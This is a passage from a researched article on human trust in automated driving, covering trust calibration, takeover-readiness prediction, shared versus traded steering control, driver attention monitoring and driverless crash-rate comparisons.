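The study shows that people can learn about a specific limit and still not act on it after at most 35 km of nearly flawless driving. By the rule of thumb above, even 35 km without a failure would justify 95% confidence only that failures happen less often than about once every 12 km. The study does not show that training is useless, because everyone who had to avoid the obstacle by themselves had received some instruction, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

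A driver who does nothing because they expect the car to act may be safe in one vehicle and crash in another. *Do you trust me?* describes drivers who had spent a couple of hours in a test car on public roads. Most of them let the car swerve to avoid a suddenly revealed hazard.

### Showing what the system can't do

Information about reliability seems to help most when people have it in mind while they work. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people used several sources to detect a signal. The researchers set each source's brightness according to its reliability, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. In another study, pilots who knew that a display of predicted aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention appropriately between the predictions and the raw data.

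The Volvo drivers had learned about the car's limits up to two weeks before the test, and nothing reminded them of those limits as they approached the obstacle. A better display could help drivers with some hazards, for example by showing that the car is losing the lane markings, but it can't warn them about a rubbish bag that the car hasn't detected.

Displays can also increase trust without making it more accurate. In Kim's simulator experiments on partial and conditional automation (SAE Levels 2 and 3), drivers trusted and accepted the car more when it gave them information about the automation, especially when sounds announced the car's next manoeuvre. This helps a driver who trusted the car too little, but it could harm one who already trusted it too much. Lee and See's first recommendation is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

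### False alarms and misses

A warning system can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to sound when something is (a miss). In 2001, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people respond to such systems. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance, in his narrower sense, means carrying on as long as the system indicates that all is well. We would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance.

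Drivers learn about false alarms much faster than misses, because they notice nearly every false alarm but can discover a miss only when they meet a real hazard. Suppose a car meets a hazard once every 10,000 km, warns of every one, and gives a false alarm once every 1,000 km. Ten of every 11 warnings are then false, and many owners will want to switch the system off.

The manufacturer responds by making the system less sensitive. It now gives one false alarm every 50,000 km but misses half of the hazards. Over the next 5,000 km, an owner's chance of hearing a false alarm falls from over 99% to about 10%, and she has a 78% chance of not meeting any hazard that the system misses. She will probably trust the system more, even though it now detects fewer hazards.

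Ford and Uber faced this choice in practice. Both limited automatic braking to avoid false alarms, which would have made their cars seem better in ordinary driving.

### Trust after a failure

People trust a system less after they see it fail, but how much less depends only partly on the size of the failure. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one, which operators could learn to work around. They found no single level of reliability at which trust collapses. Estimates ranged from 60% to 90% across studies, far below the reliability drivers expect from a car's steering.

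Trust also takes time to fall and recover. Lee and Moray modelled this with an equation in which the effect of a fault is largest immediately and then fades exponentially. The equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

Ebinger and colleagues tracked this process in a third drive, during which the simulated car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. They asked drivers to rate their trust eight times in about 15 minutes. Trust dropped immediately after the failure and then recovered completely. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure began, but only until it ended.

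Such a quick recovery would make sense if the drivers had known that someone had fixed the fault, but they had no such information. Two serious failures in 33 km are evidence that the car is dangerous, and the few kilometres that followed were not enough to outweigh them. Drivers in the second Volvo experiment also seem to have given too little weight to a failure. The car had drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes before the obstacle appeared, which should have warned them that it made mistakes, yet five of the 16 still hit the rubbish bag.

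Explaining why the automation failed could help drivers decide how much to trust it again. Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault, presumably because they know when to expect trouble. If a car reported "lane markings lost" after a swerve, its driver would know to watch the lane markings.

Drivers also respond more to failures that are easy to notice. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, exposed 38 drivers of a simulated Level 3 car to two failures of its screens. In one, the turn signals disappeared from the screens, and in the other, the car suffered a ransomware attack. Drivers took over and stopped what they were doing more often after the ransomware attack. But a more noticeable failure isn't necessarily more dangerous.

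### Measuring trust

Measured trust can depend on when people are asked about it. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether an early or a late failure damages trust more, whereas Ebinger and colleagues found no difference. They think differences in method explain much of the conflict. One study measured trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. Another added up ratings from the whole session, which ended before people could show the full effect of a late failure. Frequent ratings avoid both problems, though asking every two minutes may make drivers think harder about whether to trust the car.

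Some researchers infer trust from behaviour instead. *Do you trust me?* used no trust questionnaire and concluded from drivers' inaction that they trusted the car, but some may have been too surprised to respond. Researchers who infer trust from reliance also cannot use trust to explain that reliance. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, come close to this problem when they say that an absence of misuse and disuse reflects calibrated trust, but a driver might use a feature appropriately only because her employer requires it.

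### Is trust the right target?

Designers may gain little by trying to calibrate trust if trust ratings predict behaviour poorly. Ebinger and colleagues describe the evidence from driving as mixed, since several studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others found none. Lee and See mention a 1993 result that was the opposite of what questionnaire scores would suggest: people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

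The 1993 questionnaire measured a general tendency to trust automation, so it is weak evidence of trust in a particular system. On Lee and See's account, trust and reliance should be only loosely linked, because workload, self-confidence and risk also affect what people do. Two drivers who trust a car equally should behave differently if one is in a traffic jam and the other is passing a school. Trust ratings are therefore more useful for comparing designs across many people than for predicting what one driver will do.

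A more serious objection is that asking users to calibrate their trust shifts the designer's burden to them. The manufacturer knows which objects its sensors tend to miss, while the driver has to guess. If she guesses wrong and crashes, investigators may list her overreliance as a cause.

Lee and See can reply that most of their advice is for designers. They recommend simplifying the automation, showing how its past performance depended on the situation, and sometimes choosing a less capable system that people can understand better. They also propose giving the automation final authority over some decisions that leave no time for a human to respond. On this view, widespread overtrust is evidence of bad design.

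The reply is convincing for failures frequent or regular enough for people to learn from. It is much weaker for rare and catastrophic ones, because no owner can drive far enough to learn how often they happen, and because the Volvo drivers crashed even after training. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that she is still driving and the car is only assisting her.

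## Predicting whether a driver can take over

A car that still depends on its driver could check whether she is ready before giving her control. With a fixed time budget, a driver watching the road gets as long to take over as one absorbed in a film. Herzberger and colleagues drew the abilities of driver and car as two overlapping areas. They wanted to turn this drawing into something a car could calculate while driving, which they call the confidence horizon.

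### Two points on the road

The car estimates how far ahead it can still drive safely by itself and the point from which the driver could drive safely. If the driver will be ready before the car reaches its limit, there is a stretch of road on which either could drive safely. This stretch is the safety buffer, and the driver can take over anywhere within it. If the car reaches its limit first, there is a safety gap in which neither can drive safely. This gap is the control deficit described earlier.

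Herzberger and colleagues describe a broken-down car in the centre lane of a three-lane motorway. In the version their group at RWTH Aachen University later tested, fast traffic fills the left lane, the right lane is free, and the automation is unable or not allowed to change lanes.

Suppose the car detects an obstacle 10 seconds ahead at 130 km/h, a distance of 361 metres. It cannot give the driver all 10 seconds, because it needs room to stop if she fails to respond. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 82 metres, so the car must start braking within 7.7 seconds. Gentler braking at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, so it must start within 5.5 seconds. If the driver needs 6 seconds to get ready, she has a buffer of 1.7 seconds in the first case and half a second too little in the second. The buffer therefore depends partly on how hard a stop the designer will accept.

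When the car detects the obstacle, it compares the two estimates. If there is no buffer, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at once. With only 3 seconds to the obstacle, for example, it would have to brake hard within 0.7 seconds, which leaves no time to involve the driver. If there is a buffer, the car issues a takeover request and observes her response. If she seems ready, it hands over control. If she does not and there is still time, it warns her again. If she is still not ready when the car is about to run out of room to brake, it cancels the handover and brakes.

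In the 2022 design, the car also tells the driver that she is not allowed to take over during the manoeuvre. This keeps her from grabbing the wheel in confusion, but if the car has underestimated her ability to take over, it stops her from steering into the free right lane.

The car's estimate of its own abilities can also be wrong. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, a confidence horizon would have shown a clear road until just before the impact. The method helps only with limits that the car can detect in time.

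### Judging readiness from the first glances

The driver's half of the calculation is harder. In 2023, the Aachen researchers wrote that they knew of no valid set of measurements, taken while the car is driving itself, that predicts how well a person will take over. They proposed waiting for the takeover request and watching what the driver does next, which Flemisch and his co-workers call a diagnostic takeover request.

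To predict whether a driver can take over safely, researchers record where many drivers look after a takeover request and classify each takeover as safe or unsafe. If some sequences of glances occur mainly before unsafe takeovers, a car can compare another driver's glances with them. This comparison does not require data on whether the driver was reading or daydreaming before the request.

In UDV's experiment, 90% of distracted drivers had looked at the road about 4 seconds before 90% had switched off the automation. A car that could predict from a driver's first glances whether she can take over might therefore do so about 4 seconds sooner, which is 144 metres at 130 km/h. UN Regulation 157 limits how the car could use this time, because it normally requires a wait of at least 10 seconds before a minimum risk manoeuvre begins, but the car could still give a second warning earlier.

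### Two studies with Tetris

The Aachen group tested the idea on 50 people in a driving simulator. Each person spent 15 minutes in the centre lane at 130 km/h with a Level 2 feature on, and did not have to hold the wheel. Then the broken-down car appeared with its hazard lights flashing. Half the participants could play Tetris on a tablet while driving. The researchers allowed this misuse because they wanted about half of all takeovers to fail, to compare good ones with bad ones.

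A takeover counted as safe if the driver made an emergency stop or swerved into the free lane. It counted as unsafe if she swerved into the occupied lane or hit the broken-down car or the guardrail.

The group repeated the study with 38 new people in another simulator, keeping the mirrors and displays in exactly the same positions. It used four cameras instead of the head-mounted eye tracker, which had trouble with sudden head movements.

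The researchers reported results as percentages of all participants. In the first study, for example, 34% of all participants took over safely without the game and 14% did so with it. The rates within each group are as follows.

| Study | Safe takeovers without the game | Safe takeovers with the game |
|---|---|---|
| First, 50 people | 17 of 25 (68%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Second, 38 people | 14 of 17 (82%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |

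The game clearly made takeovers worse, by about 40 percentage points in each study. The evidence about glances is much weaker. The researchers recorded glances at six areas: the road, the three mirrors, the instrument cluster behind the wheel and the screen in the centre of the dashboard. If each glance goes to a different area from the one before, there are 30 possible sequences of two glances and 150 of three. With 88 drivers in total, most sequences occurred rarely or not at all.

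The researchers highlighted a glance sequence if at least two people showed it and more than half of them then took over unsafely. Of the 88 takeovers, 41 were unsafe. At that rate, even if glances were unrelated to safety, a sequence shown by two people would meet this standard 21% of the time, and one shown by three people 45% of the time, so some of the highlighted sequences are probably coincidences. The researchers also searched the two datasets together. A stricter test would have been to find sequences in the first 50 drivers' data and check how well they predicted the other 38 takeovers.

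Takeovers failed most often when the driver's first glance was at the centre screen. But the researchers had mounted the Tetris tablet in the centre of the dashboard, so this glance may mainly show who was playing. A system that ignored glances and predicted failure for everyone with the game would have been right for 61 of the 88 drivers (69%), so glances are useful only if they improve on that accuracy.

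The meaning of a glance also depends on the car's layout. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, observed 30 people on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself. After a takeover request, they looked away from the road towards the instrument cluster. The Aachen researchers doubt that warnings there help drivers, and suggest showing them on the centre screen or projecting them onto the windscreen. This may help, but it would change where drivers look first, so the manufacturer would have to collect the glance data again.

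### Should drivers see the horizon?

Herzberger and colleagues' 2022 design projected both horizons as bars onto the driver's view of the road, marking how far the car could drive and where the human could take over. The Aachen group had asked 12 people to sketch their own displays for the broken-down car, with either 10 or 3 seconds to a collision. Only one would have shown drivers the horizon directly. Five would have shown the car's half under certain conditions, and six would never have shown it. Participants found it confusing or uncanny for a car to predict what they could do.

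Most of them also did not fully understand the situations with a safety gap. They could not see why a failing system could still give them information. A car may detect an obstacle and still be unable to steer round it. A driver who doesn't know this may take a detailed warning as a sign that the car has everything under control.

The exercise was too small to settle the design, but it gives a good reason to use the horizon internally and show drivers something simpler. In its next experiment, the group covered the occupied lane with a translucent red wall and drew a green arrow into the free lane.

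### Three ways of handing over

That experiment is the closest the group has come to testing the whole idea. Twenty people used a simulated car at SAE Level 3 or 4 and did something other than driving until they had to take over. In one situation they had to avoid a broken-down car on the motorway, and in the other a vehicle approached from the right at a rural junction. Each person faced both situations twice but experienced only one of three designs.

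Six people used the baseline design, in which the car sounded a warning and immediately switched off its automation. Another seven had the same warning, but the car made an emergency stop if they did not respond. The last seven used the attention-sensitive design, in which the car assessed from their first reactions whether they were ready, then handed over control, waited and warned them again, or kept control and braked. Drivers could override the automatic braking in both designs that had it.

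The researchers had expected the attention-sensitive design to produce the most successful takeovers. It did better than the baseline at the junction but worse on the motorway. People in all three groups were more successful the second time.

With six or seven people per design, a single driver makes up about 15% of a group, so neither result is reliable. The baseline should also have been easy to beat, because it gave drivers less time than a Level 3 car should. The researchers suspect the more complex design had side effects. A driver who gets warnings, arrows and a coloured wall within a few seconds may need time to interpret them, but the experiment did not test this separately.

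The group then searched the recordings for a pattern that separated successful from unsuccessful takeovers. Of the successful drivers, 87% looked at the road, gripped the wheel and then braked or steered sensibly, each within a certain time. Of the unsuccessful drivers, 95% did not look at the road, did not grip the wheel, and either did nothing or did something dangerous.

These figures overstate how well a car could predict a takeover. The researchers checked the patterns on the same data in which they found them, and each driver contributed several takeovers. The last step also nearly defines the result, since a driver who does nothing in front of an obstacle has already failed. Looking and gripping alone identified 82% of both kinds of takeover. This figure is more useful because a car could observe both before the driver acts, but it also comes from the data used to find the pattern.

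Mirror glances were a poor predictor of whether a driver could take over. Only 11.7% of successful drivers looked at any mirror more than once. UDV had treated a look in the mirror as a sign that a driver understood the situation, but many of these drivers evidently avoided a crash without a second look, perhaps through luck or because the arrow on the display showed some of them which lane was free.

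In *Pattern handler*, Usai, Mandischer and Flemisch (2025) continue the group's work on these patterns, using real and virtual models of them to regulate how driver and car divide control. But there appears to be no published test of confidence horizons or diagnostic takeover requests on a fresh set of drivers in real traffic.

### Cameras, pulses and driving styles

Other researchers have tried to predict readiness with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in labelled examples. Deo and Trivedi (2018) made an early attempt in *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*. They filmed drivers for 2 hours and 10 minutes in an automated car already on sale, had people rate how ready each driver looked, and trained software to estimate those ratings.

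Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, report much more impressive results. They used three cameras in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds to record the head, hands and posture of 30 drivers. Their software classifies a driver as ready or not ready from the last 1.6 seconds of video, and is fast enough to run while the car is moving. They report an accuracy of up to 95.8%, but their detailed results list that figure as precision (the share of positive classifications that were correct) and give the highest accuracy as 95.4%.

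The software was trained to predict the judgements of two experts, who watched the recordings and decided whether each driver was ready about two seconds after a takeover request. Nobody checked those judgements against how the takeovers went. A driver can have both hands on the wheel without having understood the traffic, and an expert watching the video could easily misjudge that driver as ready, as the software could.

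It is also unclear how well the software would work on new drivers. The researchers had 540 moments from 30 drivers, an average of 18 each, and do not state that they used different drivers for training and testing. If the same drivers appeared in both sets, the software could have learned how those individuals sit when they are ready. The researchers report using 1,222 videos for training and 398 for testing. Each moment produced three videos, one per camera, and neither number is divisible by three, so videos of at least one moment must have been in both sets. A fairer test would train the software on 29 drivers, test it on the remaining one and repeat this for each driver.

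Accuracy was only 43% using head direction alone, worse than a coin toss, and 71% using posture alone. It rose to 87% using head, hands and posture together. The Aachen group similarly found that gaze alone did not explain which takeovers succeeded, and added grip and the driver's actions.

Eye tracking also has practical problems. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, tried to predict reaction times from drivers' pupils and eye movements in the 5 seconds before they took over, but could use only 108 of 168 takeovers, from 27 of 42 participants. A car can't leave out drivers whose data are unusable, as researchers can, because it has to decide what to do with every driver.

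Predictions can account for differences between drivers by being fitted to the individual. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*, found this promising in a simulator study of 32 people, in which measurements over 9 to 14 seconds worked best. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024), in *Once a driver, always a driver*, studied 38 Porsche employees and found that their manual driving style, such as how closely they followed other cars, was related to how they took over from automation, even after allowing for driving experience.

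A car could learn its owner's driving style on ordinary trips, without staging any emergencies. But driving style changes slowly, so it cannot show whether the owner is engrossed in a film today. A personal model would also have little data on someone who has borrowed or just bought the car, and drivers are slowest in their first few takeovers.

*Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that existing models often fail with new situations or new groups of drivers. It proposes storing past takeovers instead. For each new request, the car would look for cases with a similar driver, activity and traffic situation, pick the one that went best, and give the driver the same time budget. If the driver took 2 seconds longer than the earlier one, the car would add 2 seconds to the budget it stored for next time.

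Mostafavi and colleagues' proposal is easy to understand, but they have not yet validated it, and two of its rules look unsafe. The first chooses the similar case that went best, which favours unusually quick or lucky drivers. The second allows 4 seconds if the car finds no similar case, although an unfamiliar situation is a reason to give the driver more time. They call the 4 seconds conservative and attribute it to UN Regulation 157, but in the regulation it is only the deadline for a more insistent warning, not the time the driver has to take over.

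### False alarms and misses

When a car predicts whether its driver is ready to take over, a miss means it gives control to an unready driver, and a false alarm means it warns a ready driver again or stops unnecessarily.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether software can identify unready drivers. If 85% of takeovers go well, software that predicts success every time is 85% accurate and never identifies an unready driver. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used gaze, heart rate, sweating and the traffic situation to reach 84.3% accuracy, but their F1 score was only 64.0%. An F1 score is high only if the software finds most of the cases it is looking for and is usually right when it reports one.

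Some studies report accuracy separately for successful and failed takeovers. *Highly automated driving* tested whether people's visual attention and executive abilities, the mental skills used to plan and switch between tasks, predict how they take over. Its best model recognised 79.4% of successful takeovers but only 60.4% of failed ones. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Braunagel and colleagues that used how long a driver had looked away, what the driver was doing and how complex the traffic was. It would have warned drivers before 63% of poor takeovers and given no warning before 87% of adequate ones.

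The usefulness of such a system depends on how often takeovers go badly. The table applies Braunagel's rates to 1,000 takeovers. The top row uses roughly the failure rate in the two Tetris studies, and the other two rows use invented rates.

| Takeovers that would go badly | Bad ones caught | Bad ones missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 296 | 174 | 69 | 81% |
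| 10% | 63 | 37 | 117 | 35% |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 129 | 5% |

A system may perform very well in a simulator where researchers have arranged for half the takeovers to fail. Failures are much rarer on the road, so the same system could be wrong 19 out of 20 times when it predicts one there. This assumes that its error rates stay the same outside the laboratory, which is probably optimistic.

If 1% of takeovers would go badly, the system raises about 20 false alarms for every bad takeover it catches, so the car's response to an alarm matters a great deal. A second chime barely bothers a driver who is ready, so 20 needless chimes may be acceptable if they prevent one crash, although drivers who hear too many may stop taking them seriously. Twenty needless stops in a motorway lane would be much harder to justify, since each could cause a crash.

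A designer could reduce the misses by making the system flag drivers more readily, but it would then give more false alarms. At Braunagel's rates, more than a third of the drivers who were about to take over badly would get no extra warning. The car would hand them control as if they were ready, so it would still need emergency braking that keeps working after the handover.

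## Keeping the driver engaged or removing the driver

If a car cannot reliably predict whether its driver is ready to take over, designers can try to keep her ready all the time or build a car that never needs a driver. To keep her ready, they can have her always steer together with the car, or make the car check that she is watching the road and switch off its assistance if she isn't.

### Steering together

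Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report, which introduced the ten levels, also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they take turns. With adaptive cruise control, the driver and the car trade control of speed, since only one of them sets it at any moment. In haptic shared control, the driver and the car both apply force to the steering wheel, and the driver feels the car's force through her hands.

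A simple version works like a spring. The car calculates the steering angle it would choose, and a motor pulls the wheel towards that angle, pulling harder the further the wheel is from it. Suppose the motor adds 0.5 newton metres for each degree of difference. If the software would turn the wheel 6 degrees left for a bend and the driver has turned it only 2, she feels a pull of 2 newton metres to the left. She can follow the pull or resist it, and the system stays on in both cases. If the car loses the lane markings and stops steering, the pull disappears, which she may notice sooner than a symbol changing colour. A stiffer spring keeps the car closer to its intended path but is harder to overcome when that path is wrong.

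In 2003, Flemisch and colleagues proposed horse riding as a model for this kind of cooperation. A horse can see obstacles and follow a path by itself, and horse and rider communicate through forces and touch. On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely. On a loose rein, the horse finds its own way and the rider corrects it occasionally, always keeping hold of the reins. H-Mode, a design based on this metaphor, lets a driver move between tight and loose rein. In the 2008 simulator test, the drivers who stayed on the road when the automation failed were those using loose rein.

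### The Delft debate

Researchers disagree about whether shared control is worth having. De Winter and colleagues held this debate in human factors lectures for ten years before publishing it. David Abbink argues for shared control, Joost de Winter argues for traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink thinks a driver who is still responsible for the car should share control with it. The forces on the wheel keep her informed without a warning light, and she stays in practice. She can also correct the car by reflex, as people do to keep their balance on a bicycle. He cites a simulator study in which drivers with shared control stayed closer to the lane centre than drivers steering alone or the car with nobody holding the wheel. He accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility for it.

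De Winter replies that the benefits are small. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers were on average 7.4 cm from the lane centre with shared control and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which would add about 15% to the car's energy in a crash. The forces can be too weak to feel, so a driver may be wrong about whether the system is on. If she wants to stay in her lane when the system steers to overtake, the two push against each other. Drivers who find this unpleasant may switch the system off.

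De Winter uses an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on swerving to avoid a pedestrian to compare automated steering with shared control. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the car steers alone, 55 if it shares control using strong forces and 228 if it uses weak ones. Shared control leads to more collisions because the driver also has to steer correctly, which some drivers in the experiment failed to do.

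Abbink wants to leave emergency functions out of the comparison because they act only at the last moment and nobody relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter says this removes a counterexample from the debate. Abbink has the better argument, because drivers don't have time to become complacent during a swerve that lasts a second or two, but they do during half an hour on a motorway. The experiment does show, however, that drivers can still make mistakes when a design keeps their skill available.

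Petermeijer finds gaps in the arguments on both sides. Abbink claims that a driver who is physically engaged is also mentally engaged, but there is little evidence for this, and after long use her mind may wander even with her hands on the wheel. De Winter argues that human error causes most crashes, but this doesn't show that automation would do better. Petermeijer also describes a test-track study that compared traded and shared control using the same control software, which steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over, while with shared control the wheel pushed back as they corrected the car's path. Drivers found neither pleasant but preferred shared control.

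They agree that the better choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a quiet motorway, the car can often warn the driver well before it reaches its limits, so traded control does better, provided the car can also bring itself to safety. At medium complexity, the limits are harder to foresee, so shared control does better because a driver who is already steering can correct the car as soon as it goes wrong. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to be switched off.

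This hypothesis is sensible, but de Winter and colleagues illustrate it with curves that are not based on measurements. Few experiments have compared the two approaches directly, and most of the evidence on shared control comes from simulators. Designers also can't always tell beforehand how complex a road will be. The motorway on which Walter Huang died, for example, was simple for his Tesla to follow until the lane lines split.

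### Limits that move with the fault

A shared-control system needs a rule for how much force the automation may use. Some designs adjust the assistance to the operator's state, such as her workload. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) show how such a rule can fail.

In one example, a pilot has to keep an aircraft's nose at a changing target angle. The system measures workload by how far and how fast the pilot moves the controls, and is designed to keep it between an upper and a lower limit. In an earlier version, the computer calculated those limits from the aircraft's actual flight. If a fault made the assistance push the nose steadily in one direction, the pilot's workload would change as he corrected for it, and so would the aircraft's path. The limits would shift with the path, so the disturbed workload would still fall within them and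 the harmful assistance would continue.

Uzun and Yildiz address this by running a model of the same pilot flying without assistance and calculating the limits from it. They express each limit as a barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the system is within the limit. At every moment, the computer changes the assistance the automation requested only as much as needed to keep all these quantities from falling below zero. Zero assistance always meets this condition, so there is always a permitted choice.

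The method was tested only in a computer simulation of an F-16, with an equation in place of the pilot. Without the new limits, four kinds of fault in the assistance increased the tracking error by 8% to 77% compared with the simulated pilot flying alone. With the limits, the error ranged from 13% lower to 11% higher. The limits also made properly working assistance less helpful, as it reduced the error by 30% without them but by only 13% with them.

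The method also assumes that the computer has access to the pilot's goal, which in the simulation was the target angle. A car would have to detect whether its driver meant to change lanes, and de Winter's objection about conflicts at the wheel is that no car can always do this.

### Making drivers watch

Most Level 2 cars take over the steering and then check whether the driver is paying attention. A sensor in the steering column can detect whether she is turning the wheel slightly, and a camera can estimate where she is looking. If she fails the check, the car shows a symbol, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow to a stop and lock her out of the feature for the rest of the trip.

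IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to attention warnings during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only through the steering wheel. The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For roughly half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

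Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalations fell by 64%, while the rate of first warnings rose by 26%. As the month went on, drivers looked away more, did other things more and had both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings. They had learned to nudge the wheel before a warning escalated and then go back to what they were doing.

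So the warnings changed behaviour, but drivers learned to satisfy the sensor. The threat of a lockout didn't deter everyone. Drivers let the warnings continue to a lockout 16 times, and one driver accounted for 12 of those. The study had only 14 drivers, so it cannot show how common either pattern is among owners, and it didn't measure crashes. Shorter lapses are probably safer, but the benefit shrinks if drivers have more of them.

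IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel, for four weeks each. The drivers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo improved the attention reminders partway through the study, yet the group that drove after this update was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. The researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on motorways, so this doesn't prove that the new reminders failed. In IIHS's earlier study of Pilot Assist, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers who had got used to the system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

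A driver-facing camera is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, which a driver can satisfy by nudging the wheel, but it checks only where the driver seems to be looking. Ford's system could register a driver looking at a phone as watching the road. Even a perfect camera could not detect whether a driver would act on what she saw, and nearly all the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had been watching the road.

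### Ratings and rules for attention monitoring

In March 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards in Level 2 systems (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). To earn a "good" rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must not discourage the driver from steering or operate when automatic emergency braking is switched off.

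None of the 14 systems earned a "good" rating. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. IIHS appears to have published no newer safeguard ratings as of late October 2026. The table shows five of the 14.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features must stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
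| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot (2023 software) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |

Of the 14 systems rated, BlueCruise and Ford's other system had the best driver monitoring, yet BlueCruise was in use in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. The ratings show whether a car has certain safeguards, which is useful to a buyer, but not how well they work on the road. They are also ageing, as IIHS tested Autopilot software from before the December 2023 recall, so the rating doesn't cover the checks Tesla added then.

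UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including the members of the European Union. A car must monitor whether its driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if she is not, and stop if she still doesn't respond.

Ratings from Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, are not legally binding, but manufacturers want high ones. The 2026 ratings give points for cameras that track the driver's eyes and head. The criteria cover both single long looks away and repeated short ones that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit before his crash.

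### Skipping the standby driver

Some developers concluded that no amount of monitoring would be enough. Around 2012, Google let employees try a motorway driving system that they had to supervise. Cameras recorded them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones, according to John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. Google dropped the product and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver. De Winter and colleagues note that others have also urged manufacturers to "skip Level 3".

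The strategy of removing the driver aims to reach driverless operation without selling any system that falls in the unsafe valley. The drawback is that a company may have nothing to sell for years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would build a driverless car for ride-hailing by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up the venture that was developing the technology and returned to driver assistance, including BlueCruise.

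Skipping levels also doesn't remove the standby driver from development. Companies test unfinished cars with a human supervisor, as Uber did in Tempe, so employees face the monitoring problem instead of customers. A company can train its test drivers and watch them more closely than it can its customers, though Uber did neither well enough.

### Driverless crash rates

Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars in the United States that publishes enough mileage data for others to calculate crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, is by Waymo's own researchers. It compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human drivers' rates of police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same cities.

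*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison by IIHS researchers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The preprint appeared in July 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. Companies have to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, including doubtful cases.

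| Comparison | Crashes counted | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers, 56.7 million miles | Between vehicles at junctions, with an injury | 96% lower | 87% to 99% lower |
| | Between vehicles at junctions, with an airbag deployed | 91% lower | 76% to 98% lower |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | All that a person would report | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
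| | Waymo rear-ended another vehicle | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| | Another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |

The pattern makes sense because an automated car monitors the road continuously, so it should rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but it has less influence over whether a human driver runs into it.

Waymo reported that by June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. It also estimated that it had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95%.

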